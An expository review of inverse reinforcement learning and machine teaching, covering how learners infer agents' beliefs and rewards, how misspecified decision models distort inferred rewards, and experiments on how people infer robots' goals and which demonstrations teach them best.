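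Evidence about the agent's internal workings can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he will. Her call is consistent with either explanation. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. This only works if a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it, and human brains have no such labels.

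*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets the researcher fix some parts of the decision model and learn the others from behaviour. Its framework models how an agent forms beliefs from its observations separately from how it acts on those beliefs, so a study of doctors, for instance, could look for biased beliefs as well as goals. Fixing some parts avoids the impossibility result, but the accuracy of the answer then depends on the choice of what to fix.

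### Inferring what the agent believes

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed the idea of known goals into a method for agents with a false picture of their controls. They assume that a person acts almost optimally for the world as the person imagines it. If T̂(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the person gives to landing in state s′ after action a, then the values behind their choices satisfy

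Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), which is a softened form of the Boltzmann rule. Ordinary methods put the real transitions into these equations and solve for the reward. Reddy and colleagues first take tasks with known rewards and solve for T̂, then keep T̂ fixed and infer the reward in a new task.

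One known task isn't enough for the learner to work out what the person believes the buttons do. If the person is always heading for the same square, the learner can explain every press by supposing the person believes every button leads straight there. This explanation fails when the person heads for many different targets.

In a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid, the user had the four direction buttons mixed up. The learner inferred the wrong rewards when it assumed that the user understood the buttons, but accurate ones when it used the learned T̂. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than using known rewards first, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

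Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions were best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. To assist the players, the researchers' software used these inferred beliefs to work out where a player expected a button press to take the lander, then chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

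This is indirect evidence that the software had found the players' real beliefs. The assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30 per cent, which may itself have made the game easier. The players' goals were known throughout, so the study didn't test whether the method infers people's rewards correctly.

Estimating goals and beliefs together becomes more practical with a prior on the beliefs. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward and the believed transitions that maximise the average, over the expert's recorded moves, of

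log π(a | s) + λ log T̂(s′ | s, a)

The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs explain the expert's actions. The second measures how well the beliefs predict what happened next, and λ represents how accurate the learner thinks the expert's beliefs are. In the map example, a large λ favours the explanation that the robot has the correct map and a mud cost of 3, which is right for most robots but wrong for the one with the false map.

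Without such a prior, the learner can't tell whether an expert chose an action because the result was valuable or because the expert overestimated the chance of reaching it. On a five-by-five grid, the expert walked to a goal in one corner. With λ at 0.001, the learner gave that corner only a 0.21 probability of being the target, and its estimate of the expert's beliefs included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. With λ at 0.5, the probability rose to 0.43.

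A high λ also helps by making the learner plan for the worst in unfamiliar situations. It forces T̂ to be accurate where the expert went, but elsewhere the fitting process pushes T̂ towards outcomes that are bad for the learner's own policy. This robustness comes from believing that the expert understands the world well. On simulated walking and running robots, Wei and colleagues' two algorithms beat existing methods in six of nine settings. They leave experts with biased beliefs to future work.

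### How far a wrong decision model distorts the reward

No model of how a person makes decisions will be perfect, so it matters how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in the model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies this for a learner with unlimited data. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, possibly with a different positive β. If the learner only needs to identify the best policies, it is enough that the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes perfect optimality has no such guarantee if its decision model is wrong in any way.

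A wrong β is harmless here because the learner can compensate by scaling all the reward weights together, but it can't do this if it already knows one of the weights. Suppose the robot's penalty for mud is 3 points and its β is 2, so that it takes the two-step detour 88 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 and knows that the penalty for a step is 1 point expects the robot to take the detour 73 per cent of the time if the mud penalty is 3, and 95 per cent of the time if it is 5. If the learner sees only this street, it will eventually become certain that the penalty is 5, because that fits the robot's behaviour better.

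A small error in the learner's assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the reward it infers. Skalse and Abate expected otherwise in 2022, but proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when the functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, no bound below 0.5 holds for the error in the inferred reward.

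The lawn example from the discussion of potential shaping shows why. A bonus for stepping onto the grass and a matching penalty for leaving it have no effect on behaviour, so the learner can't rule them out, however large they are. But they cancel only at the discount factor the learner assumed. If the bonus is a million points and the discount factor is off by 0.001, each move that ends on the lawn is left with a spurious 1,000 points, far more than the penalties for mud and steps. A slightly wrong belief about the transitions causes the same problem when rewards can depend on where a move ends.

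They also prove that, for any decision model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. On the first street, a robot with a mud penalty of 2.01 takes the detour 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with a mud penalty of 1.99 takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. The robots behave almost identically but rank the two routes in opposite order, so the distance between their rewards is 1. Confusing the two rewards would lose only a hundredth of a point on this street, but the distance doesn't reflect this because it measures losses relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

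These are all worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might remove the bad pairs. For example, a learner that considers only mud, recharging and steps can't represent the lawn bonus. Such a restriction is a prior belief about the agent's goals, and the rewards it allows have to include the true one.

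Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also begin with a bad case. When actions are continuous, one can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the learner's model, but whose demonstrations lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They then prove that, under certain conditions,

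expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × model error

Model error is the average divergence between the person's real and assumed action probabilities in the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the weights move away from their best values. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If this condition holds, every improvement in the decision model lowers the limit on the reward error. In tests on grids and Lunar Lander, with simulated biases and human data, small model errors didn't produce large reward errors.

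The two sets of theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of weights fits the data best, which excludes the lawn bonus. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, and that it is unclear when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails. Their result is more relevant to a learner with a few well-chosen features, while the pessimistic theorems apply to a learner that allows almost any reward.

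Even then, the model error has to be small, but the usual assumptions about people may be far off. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, the inferred reward was much less accurate when the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it knew the agent's type of irrationality.

### Learning directly from labelled behaviour

If a learner has enough examples of behaviour with known rewards, it may not need an explicit decision model. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour. For each training task, the network receives some of the agent's movements and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. It can then predict the reward of any state in a new task from the agent's movements in that task. They prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the predictions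 approach the average reward under the correct posterior. The agents in the new tasks must behave the same way as those in the training tasks.

The movements don't have to be attempts at the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means no progress, a policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, against 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator or assume that it is competent scored zero or below. In a simpler reaching task, the network also inferred rewards well from demonstrators that consistently went to the wrong place. It could learn to correct for that error, whereas random errors were harder to correct because they destroy information.

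This approach needs a large amount of labelled data. The main tests used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. When Schwarzer and colleagues cut the data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each, the score on the pick-and-place task with poor demonstrations fell from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labels didn't cover part of the space that a policy might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks there that the policy could exploit.

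The labels in these experiments came from a simulator. To label human behaviour, someone would have to know what the people wanted, and Schwarzer and colleagues describe learning from estimated rewards as an open problem. The method also depends on the agents not changing how they decide. Suppose the network learned from robots whose maps show every detour as two steps shorter than it is. It would correctly learn that a 73 per cent detour rate on the first street means a mud cost of 1. If an engineer then corrected the maps, a robot with a mud cost of 3 would take the detour equally often, and the network would still output a cost of 1. A person who began to exaggerate their movements to teach could cause the same kind of error.

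## Whether people infer a robot's goals in this way

When the learner is a person, inverse reinforcement learning is a hypothesis about how that person thinks. A simpler possibility is imitation learning, in which the person expects the agent to repeat what it did in similar situations, without considering its goals.

The two hypotheses often lead to the same predictions. Suppose an onlooker has only seen the delivery robot take two extra steps to avoid the mud on the first street. If the robot returns to that street, both kinds of onlooker expect a detour. On the second street, where a detour takes four extra steps, an imitator still expects one. An onlooker who infers the cost of mud, starting with equal priors on 1, 3 and 5 points and assuming β = 1, gives a 54 per cent chance that the robot will walk through it. A good experiment therefore has to include situations where the two hypotheses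 lead to different predictions.

### Guessing where someone is heading

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compared people's guesses about an agent's goal with those of a Bayesian learner. Participants watched a dot move across a grid with a wall in the middle and three marked goals, A, B and C. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien that was heading to one of the goals and could pass through gaps in walls but not through the walls themselves. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

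The Bayesian learner assumes that the agent incurs a penalty proportional to the length of each move until it reaches its goal, and that the agent chooses moves by the Boltzmann rule. The learner combines this decision model with a prior over the goals using Bayes' theorem.

Baker and colleagues tested three versions of the prior. In the first, the agent has a single fixed goal. In the second, it may change its goal after any move, with probability γ. In the third, it may have a subgoal, a place it wants to visit on the way. They also tested the rule of thumb that the agent is heading for whatever its latest move pointed towards. This is mathematically the same as the changing-goal version with γ = 1.

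The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Possible subgoal | Latest move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the goal during the trip (16 people) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judging an earlier goal afterwards (16 people) | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predicting a route from a new start (23 people) | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

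The rule of thumb does almost as well as the best model in the first task, because in most animations the agent's latest move points to the same goal as the rest of its path. The informative animations are those with a gap in the wall. In some of these, the agent walked around the wall, and after ten steps its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. Under the rule of thumb, the two goals are about equally likely, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. An agent heading for B could have saved steps by going through the gap, and participants took that alternative into account.

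In the third task, participants saw up to four complete trips and then judged which of two routes the agent would take from a new starting point. If trips from different places all bent through the same square, people inferred that the agent wanted to visit it. They were more confident when the bend was larger and when they had seen more trips. When an obstacle explained the bend, they didn't infer that the agent wanted to visit the square. Imitation of single moves can't easily explain these judgments, since the starting point was new.

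The results also suggest that people's assumptions about how an agent makes decisions are easy to shift. The best-fitting β was 2.0 in the first task and 0.5 in the second, so people seem to have treated the agents in the second as less reliable. The instructions for that task said that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". Baker and colleagues think this may have made people expect more erratic behaviour, though β may also have been lower because judging an earlier moment is harder.

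These correlations are strong, but they are with averages over all participants, so they don't show that each person reasons like the model. The prior that allowed for changing goals worked best in the first two tasks, and the one that allowed for subgoals worked best in the third. Baker and colleagues point out that in each task the best prior also best explained the animations themselves, so people may have adapted their assumptions to what they saw. The models also included a penalty for each move, which was not in the instructions, and Baker and colleagues call for direct tests of whether people assume such penalties.

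The bigger limitation for teaching people about robots is that participants only had to work out the alien's destination, not how much it disliked mud compared with extra steps.

### Bodies, words and slot machines

Later experiments extended the test beyond dots in mazes. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) models an agent with arms and legs that handles objects subject to gravity. A plan's probability falls exponentially with the energy its movements need, which is another form of the Boltzmann rule. In one experiment, 60 people saw someone's first move with a set of blocks and judged which of two structures the person was building, or saw the finished structure and judged which first move had led to it. The model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.88. Geometric rules of thumb, a version of the model without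 physics, and ChatGPT 5.0 (since superseded) all did worse.

People also answered faster when the model favoured one option more strongly (a correlation of −0.54 with response time), which is some evidence that the model captures part of how people reach their answers, as well as the answers themselves. In two other experiments, Shah and colleagues found correlations of 0.93 for whether the agent would use one hand or two, and 0.91 for how hard an obstacle course would be. The goal was known in both, so these experiments test people's decision model, not their inference of goals.

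A Bayesian learner considers every possible goal, which is unrealistic for people when there are hundreds. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), participants guessed which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. One model first proposes a few goals, based on which subgoals tend to occur together, and then uses Bayesian reasoning to weigh only those. It matched participants' guesses better than exact Bayesian inference over hundreds of words, and it also explained why misleading early cues led people to the wrong word. In practice, a goal that doesn't occur to an onlooker has a prior of zero until something brings it to mind.

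In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) compared reward inference with imitation. Their 43 participants watched two other people choose repeatedly between slot machines that paid out different foods. The participants couldn't see the payouts, but sometimes had to choose between the same machines for themselves. One of the people they watched shared their tastes and the other had opposite tastes.

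Copying the second person would lead participants to the worst machine, so Collette and colleagues let the imitation model reverse that person's choices. A model that inferred each machine's payouts still fitted almost every participant better than the imitation model did. The difference was clearest for the middle-ranked machine, where reversing someone's choices gives little guidance. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how much the observed person valued a machine, even when the participant had opposite tastes.

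This experiment had a different unknown from the delivery robot example. Participants had learned the two people's tastes beforehand and had to infer what the machines paid. The result shows that people can reason backwards from choices to hidden causes, but the participants were not inferring what anyone wanted.

### Teaching people how a car drives

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) studied how people learn a machine's trade-offs. They used a simulated self-driving car whose reward had five features, weighted to make it fairly assertive: closeness to another car, acceleration, change of speed, turning and distance from its goal. They wanted to choose examples of its driving from 21,216 highway situations so that people could predict what it would do in others. This is a machine teaching problem, so they needed a model of the learner.

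Their exact-inference model is the constraint method, which rules out any weights that would make the observed driving less than optimal. Huang and colleagues doubted that people could do this, because a person may not notice that one path is very slightly worse than another. In their approximate models, what matters is the distance d between the driving that the person sees and the best driving under the weights w that the person is considering. This distance can have one of two effects:

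- With a deterministic effect, the learner rules out w if d is greater than a tolerance τ, and otherwise keeps it.
- With a probabilistic effect, the learner multiplies the probability of w by exp(−λd), so no weights ever disappear completely. The number λ sets how quickly belief falls with distance.

They measured the distance in three ways:

- The reward-based distance is the reward that the observed driving loses under w, compared with the best driving.
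- The Euclidean distance is the average physical gap between the two paths at the same moments.
- The strategy-based distance is zero if both paths follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front of the other car, and infinite if they don't.

The mud example shows how these differ. An onlooker sees the robot take two extra steps around the mud and considers whether the penalty for mud might be only 1 point. If it were, the detour would be one point worse than the direct route, so the reward-based distance is 1. The exact learner rules out this penalty. A deterministic learner with a tolerance of one point keeps it, and a probabilistic learner with λ = 1 multiplies its probability by 0.37. For a learner who uses Euclidean distance, the result depends on how far apart the two routes are on the ground. A learner who compares strategies rules out the 1-point penalty if going around the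 mud counts as a different strategy from going through it.

Combining two effects with three distances gives six models, but the two effects are equivalent under the strategy-based distance, which leaves five. The probabilistic model with reward-based distance has the same formula as the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, but here the errors are interpreted as the learner's rather than the agent's. Huang and colleagues chose values of τ and λ that led the algorithm to show several different examples, because they assumed that people benefit from more than one or two. They did not fit these values to people's answers.

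The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person saw the examples chosen for one of the five approximate models or for the exact model. In each of six new test situations, people then picked the car's path from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A right answer added the confidence rating to the score, and a wrong one subtracted it.

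Under the exact model, a single example was enough, because every other candidate reward would have led to at least slightly different driving in that situation. People learned more from the examples chosen for the Euclidean, deterministic model (p = 0.025, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sets of examples were equally good). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. The number of examples doesn't seem to explain the results, since it was almost uncorrelated with performance across conditions (0.03).

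This is moderate evidence at best. Huang and colleagues chose the winning model after seeing the scores of all five, and a standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. The result still counts against the idea that people do exact inference, because in simulations an exact learner did equally well with every set of examples, including a random one.

### Seeing only one side of a trade-off

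In a follow-up, 28 people saw the car in eight random situations, as they might if nobody were trying to teach them. The examples chosen for the best approximate model led to higher scores than the random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

Huang and colleagues then noticed a pattern in the errors. In most interactions with another car, the self-driving car had two possible strategies, such as merging in front or merging behind. People who had seen only one of them did worse on tests of the other than people who had seen neither. For example, people who had seen the car only merge in front seemed to conclude that it always would, even though braking was sometimes better.

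The researchers therefore required the examples to cover every strategy, and tested this on another 53 people. Examples that met this requirement and also suited the Euclidean model beat random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159). Both coverage and a model of the learner seem to help, but the p-value of 0.049 would not be significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

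They take the errors as a sign that reward inference alone doesn't explain how people generalise. People may also learn the policy directly, use features that the model lacks, or decide which strategy the car prefers before imagining its path.

However, someone who infers rewards correctly can make the same kind of error. Before seeing anything, the onlooker with equal priors on the three mud costs gives a 65 per cent chance that the robot will walk through the mud on the second street. A robot with the true mud cost of 3 walks through that mud 73 per cent of the time, but seeing it take the detour on the first street lowers the onlooker's estimate to 54 per cent, so one honest demonstration has made the prediction worse. The errors in the driving study therefore don't show that people were copying, though they show the danger of demonstrating only one side of a trade-off.

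### Copying in one task and inferring in another

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, asked whether people copy an agent's actions or infer its rewards, and whether the best examples to show them depend on which they do. They chose one set of examples for a learner that infers rewards by the maximum entropy method, and another for an imitation learner that predicts an agent's action from what the agent did in similar states. In simulations, each kind of learner usually did much better with the examples chosen for it.

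They then tested 147 people on two tasks. In one, a program treated simulated HIV patients with either, both or neither of two drugs, depending on six blood measurements. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements. In the other task, an agent moved around a nine-by-nine grid of coloured tiles, where each of five colours had its own reward. Participants studied 12 of the program's decisions or 24 of the agent's moves, predicted nine further actions, and then described how they had made their predictions.

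In the HIV task, 78 per cent described a form of copying, such as looking for the example with the most similar blood test. Only one person described anything like inferring a reward. In the grid task, 15 per cent described copying and 27 per cent described inferring what the agent wanted, for example that it was always trying to reach a blue square. The other descriptions were too vague to classify.

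The table gives the proportion of actions that people predicted correctly.

| Task | Examples chosen for copying | Examples chosen for inferring rewards | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Coloured grid | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the HIV task, where most people copied, examples chosen for copying gave significantly better results. On the grid, the choice of examples made no significant difference, even among people who described inferring rewards. Accuracy there varied much more with the method people said they had used. The 20 who described inferring rewards were right 66 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for the 11 who described copying.

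A plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that participants could see where a step on the grid leads but had little way of knowing what a treatment does to the blood measurements. An onlooker needs to know this to infer a reward from a treatment. Lage and colleagues chose the HIV task partly because they expected its complicated transitions to make reward inference harder. They also suggest that people may copy more in unfamiliar settings. The study can't separate these explanations, and the displays also differed, with bar charts in one task and a map in the other.

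People who infer rewards may still use the wrong features. Some participants thought the agent was trying to reach the centre of the grid, although they were told that it navigated only by colour. This may be one reason people did worse overall than the simulated learners, which got 67 to 100 per cent of the same test questions right when given the examples meant for them.

### Asking people to correct a robot's mistakes

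Narayan's thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, dated May 2025 and posted in August 2026, applies a classroom method to robot behaviour. Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to explain and correct it.

The 39 participants learned about two robots on small grids. One worked much like the delivery robot, with mud to avoid and a place to recharge. The other could pick up a skateboard, which lowered the penalty for each later step. Everyone saw the same demonstrations, took tests between demonstrations and received feedback on wrong answers. Narayan adapted this procedure from Lee and colleagues. The groups differed only in the tests. One group predicted the robot's route, another also explained its prediction, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and then gave and explained the right one. The wrong routes came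 from common errors in an earlier study.

Narayan had six hypotheses about the third group, and the results supported none of them. Narayan expected the group to predict more routes correctly and to have lower regret, meaning that their predicted routes would lose less reward compared with the best ones. Narayan also expected the group to retain both advantages better after a day, feel that they understood more, and find the learning more demanding.

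On average, the two groups that wrote explanations improved between a test on the first day and another 24 to 36 hours later, while the remaining group got slightly worse. The thesis presents this as a sign of better retention, but chance could easily have produced the differences (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for regret). Only 30 people returned for the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40, so the study also doesn't show that correcting mistakes is useless.

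The written explanations are more relevant to how people learn. Two coders sorted 363 of them by type, and Narayan classified each of the 25 people who wrote them by their most frequent type. Fifteen mostly reasoned about rewards and costs. One wrote of "testing my theory of green's value", where green marked the recharging place. Two people mostly copied earlier examples, four restated the task, three described how confident or confused they were, and one fitted no category. The coders agreed on 78 per cent of the explanations that both had read, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

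Narayan's conclusion that this validates the assumption that people learn by inverse reinforcement learning is too strong. With 25 people, an observed share of 60 per cent is compatible with a true share of about 41 to 77 per cent. The demonstrations came from a lesson plan that earlier researchers had designed for learners who infer rewards, and that targeted the alternatives such learners might wrongly expect. Having to explain each answer may also have led people to think about costs when they otherwise wouldn't have. The 14 people who didn't have to write explanations might have reasoned differently.

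People's descriptions of their own reasoning can show that a way of reasoning occurs, and large differences between tasks are hard to dismiss. One person in 72 described inferring a reward in the HIV task, compared with 20 in 75 on the grid. But people may not know how they reached an answer, and many can't put it into words. In both studies, those who described inferring rewards tended to make better predictions, so the descriptions reflect some difference between people. That difference may not be in how they reasoned, because someone who pays closer attention will probably both predict better and write a clearer explanation. Collette and colleagues avoided relying on descriptions by comparing how well each method predicted a person's individual choices.

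### Where the assumption holds

The assumption that people infer rewards works well when an onlooker can see what each action leads to and has only a few possible goals to consider. In mazes and block-building, it closely predicts people's average judgements. It works badly when the effects of actions are obscure, as in the HIV task. Copying is then sensible, and anyone explaining such a system to people would do better to show them typical cases.

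Tasks like the delivery robot's fall in between. Anyone can see where a step leads, but the onlooker has to infer the relative size of several penalties, and the evidence that people do this accurately is weak. On grids, many people look for what the robot gains and loses, but a teacher can't count on them to notice that a route is slightly worse than the best one, to use the right features, or to work out from one choice when the robot would make the opposite one.

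Most of these experiments also deliberately removed the beliefs people normally bring to the task. The agents in the mazes were aliens, Lage and colleagues disguised the drugs, and Narayan replaced mud with yellow squares. Participants in the driving study presumably had opinions about how cars should behave, but the models of their learning started from a uniform prior.

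## What a demonstration tells someone who already has expectations

People will watch only a few of a robot's trips, so anyone who wants to explain the robot has to choose which ones to show. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) uses a delivery robot on a small grid, where different positions of the robot, the package and the mud give 25,600 possible demonstrations. Choosing among them requires a measure of how much a person would learn from each. The first such measures assumed a learner with no particular expectations, but a later one starts from what the person thinks the robot will do.

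### The inequalities behind a demonstration

When an optimal robot takes action a in state s, it reveals that no other action would have been better. Write μ(s, a) for the discounted feature totals the robot can expect if it takes action a and then follows its optimal policy. For the delivery robot these are its mud crossings, recharges and steps. Write μ(s, b) for the totals if it takes action b first and then follows the same policy. The reward weights w must then satisfy

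w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Researchers call this a half-space constraint because it keeps half of the possible weights. The weights that satisfy it for every state and action in a demonstration, and for every alternative action b, form the demonstration's behaviour equivalence class. A policy also has such a class, defined by the constraints at every state, including those the demonstration never visits, so it is never larger than the class of a demonstration from that policy.

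On the first street, the robot's route has one fewer mud crossing and two more steps than the direct route. On the second street, its route has one more mud crossing and four fewer steps than the detour. With a step weight of −1 and no discounting, the two inequalities put the penalty for crossing mud at no less than 2 points and no more than 4.

Some demonstrations are much more informative than others. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) describe a six-cell grid with white cells and one grey cell. One optimal trip passes beside the grey cell and leaves open whether the two colours have the same reward. Another starts in the top right corner, and the robot takes a detour around the grey cell. This second trip alone narrows the possible reward weights as much as seeing the entire policy would.

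### Covering every inequality with few demonstrations

An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes chose demonstrations one at a time to shrink the volume of the remaining weights, estimating that volume from random points. Brown and Niekum point out that this can fail badly when two actions are equally good. If the learner sees both, only weights that value them equally remain, and these form a flat slice with no volume. The method then stops, even though the slice may contain many different reward functions.

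Brown and Niekum avoid volumes altogether. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, looks for a small set of demonstrations that together produce all the inequalities defining the policy's class:

1. Compute the optimal policy and the feature totals for each state and action.
2. Write down the inequalities that define the policy's behaviour equivalence class.
3. Remove the redundant ones. If mud costs at least 2 points, an inequality saying that it costs at least 1 adds nothing.
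4. Generate demonstrations from every possible starting state, and note which of the remaining inequalities each one produces.
5. Choose the demonstration that produces the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

Covering problems are hard to solve exactly, so a standard shortcut is to take the biggest gain at each step. Brown and Niekum prove an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. For such shortcuts, this normally means that after any number of picks, the algorithm has covered at least 63 per cent as many items as the best possible set of that size. It doesn't guarantee that the final list is the shortest possible.

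In a comparison on 20 random grids with eight features, using single moves as demonstrations, Set Cover Optimal Teaching chose about 17 moves on average, and the learner then picked a wrong action in 0.7 per cent of states. The volume method stopped after about eight moves, and the learner picked a wrong action in 19 per cent of states, even with ten million random points. The volume method also took nearly three hours, while Set Cover Optimal Teaching took one second.

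More recent work extends the algorithm to several environments. A learner can't find out what recharging is worth by watching trips in a town without recharging points, however many it sees. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If a second environment allows trade-offs that the first cannot produce, some wrong weights will fit all possible feedback from the first environment but not from the second. Their algorithm therefore chooses a few environments that together produce all the inequalities, then chooses the feedback to give in each.

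The feedback can include demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the weights most, because they can rank any two routes. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations do better, because each one implies that the robot's route beats many alternatives. In tests on simple grids, the learner's policy lost no reward in ten layouts not used in teaching, but it had clear losses when the feedback was drawn at random from the same environments.

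The learner in all these tests was an algorithm that makes every inference the inequalities allow. Larian and colleagues also assume a teacher who never errs, and their selection does not account for what the learner expects.

### The most informative demonstrations on paper

The 2021 paper by Lee, Admoni and Simmons tested whether such demonstrations suit people. With three features and weight vectors of length one, the possible weights form the surface of a sphere. The class of a demonstration is a patch on that surface, and demonstrations with smaller patches rule out more weights.

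In the first of two experiments, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations in each of three tasks and then predicted the robot's route in new settings. They predicted 67 per cent of the routes correctly after demonstrations with large patches, 65 per cent after medium ones, and 61 per cent after those chosen by Set Cover Optimal Teaching. Chance could easily explain these differences (p = 0.30), and they do not show the advantage the theory predicts. The more informative a demonstration was by this measure, the less informative people tended to rate it.

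The second experiment, with 108 people, tested scaffolding, which is teaching that starts easy and builds up. One group saw five demonstrations with shrinking patches, another saw them in reverse order, and a third saw only highly informative ones. Overall accuracy was nearly identical (p = 0.98). On hard tests, the third group got 46 per cent correct, compared with 34 per cent for the group that built up gradually (p = 0.05).

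Showing people similar demonstrations in a row, with little clutter, was a simpler change and made more difference. People got 45 per cent of the hard tests right this way, compared with 31 per cent when the researchers deliberately did the opposite. Someone who sees two nearly identical streets, one with an extra patch of mud, can tell that the mud made the robot change its route.

Lee and colleagues suspected that their measure of information was at fault. It scores a demonstration the same on a second viewing as on the first, although an ideal learner would learn nothing from the repeat. They also doubted that people consider the alternatives on which the inequalities are based.

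### Alternatives that nobody has in mind

In the inequality, the robot changes one action and then returns to its optimal policy. This is easy to compute, and applying the inequality at every state defines the policy's class exactly. But for a single demonstration, the inequality can leave out the route the onlooker expected.

Suppose the first street is five squares long, with mud on the middle square and a clear pavement alongside. The robot steps onto the pavement immediately, walks along it and steps back down at the door. An onlooker who thinks mud hardly matters expected the robot to go straight down the street, and can conclude from the detour that crossing mud is at least as bad for the robot as taking two extra steps.

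None of the one-action changes produces that straight route. If the robot starts along the street instead, its optimal policy takes it onto the pavement one square later, for the same number of steps. If it steps off the pavement into the mud, it takes the same number of steps and gets muddy, which shows only that mud isn't a bonus. The other changes waste steps. The calculation therefore doesn't produce the lower limit of two steps that the onlooker would have inferred. If the robot had stayed on the street until it was next to the mud, a single change would have sent it straight through, and the calculation would have produced the limit.

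The set-cover algorithm can still teach the limit by choosing a trip that starts next to the mud. Its mistake is to misjudge how useful the first trip is to this onlooker.

Lee and colleagues argued in 2022 that one-action changes can also make a demonstration look too informative. Some of these changes produce routes that no reward function in the study's delivery task would justify, such as one that avoids mud at first and enters it later. People tend to consider only a few alternatives when they explain something, so a method that counts every one-action change includes comparisons they never make.

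### Choosing demonstrations by what the person expects

Lee and colleagues' 2022 method replaces these alternatives with routes that the person might actually expect. Suppose that someone believes the robot's weights are v. The method works out the route that would be best under v and compares its feature totals, μ(v), with the totals of the robot's real route from the same starting point:

w · (μ(robot) − μ(v)) ≥ 0

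If the two routes have the same totals, the inequality rules out nothing, because the person has seen what they expected. If the robot's route is worse under v than the expected one, the inequality rules out v and any other weights that favour the expected route.

Nobody knows exactly what the person believes, so the method works with a set B of weights they might consider possible:

1. Start with a set B based on what the person probably knows already, such as that steps are costly.
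2. Sample a number of weight vectors from B.
3. For every available demonstration, work out the route that each sampled belief would predict in that setting.
4. Compare each predicted route with the robot's real one, and write down the resulting inequalities.
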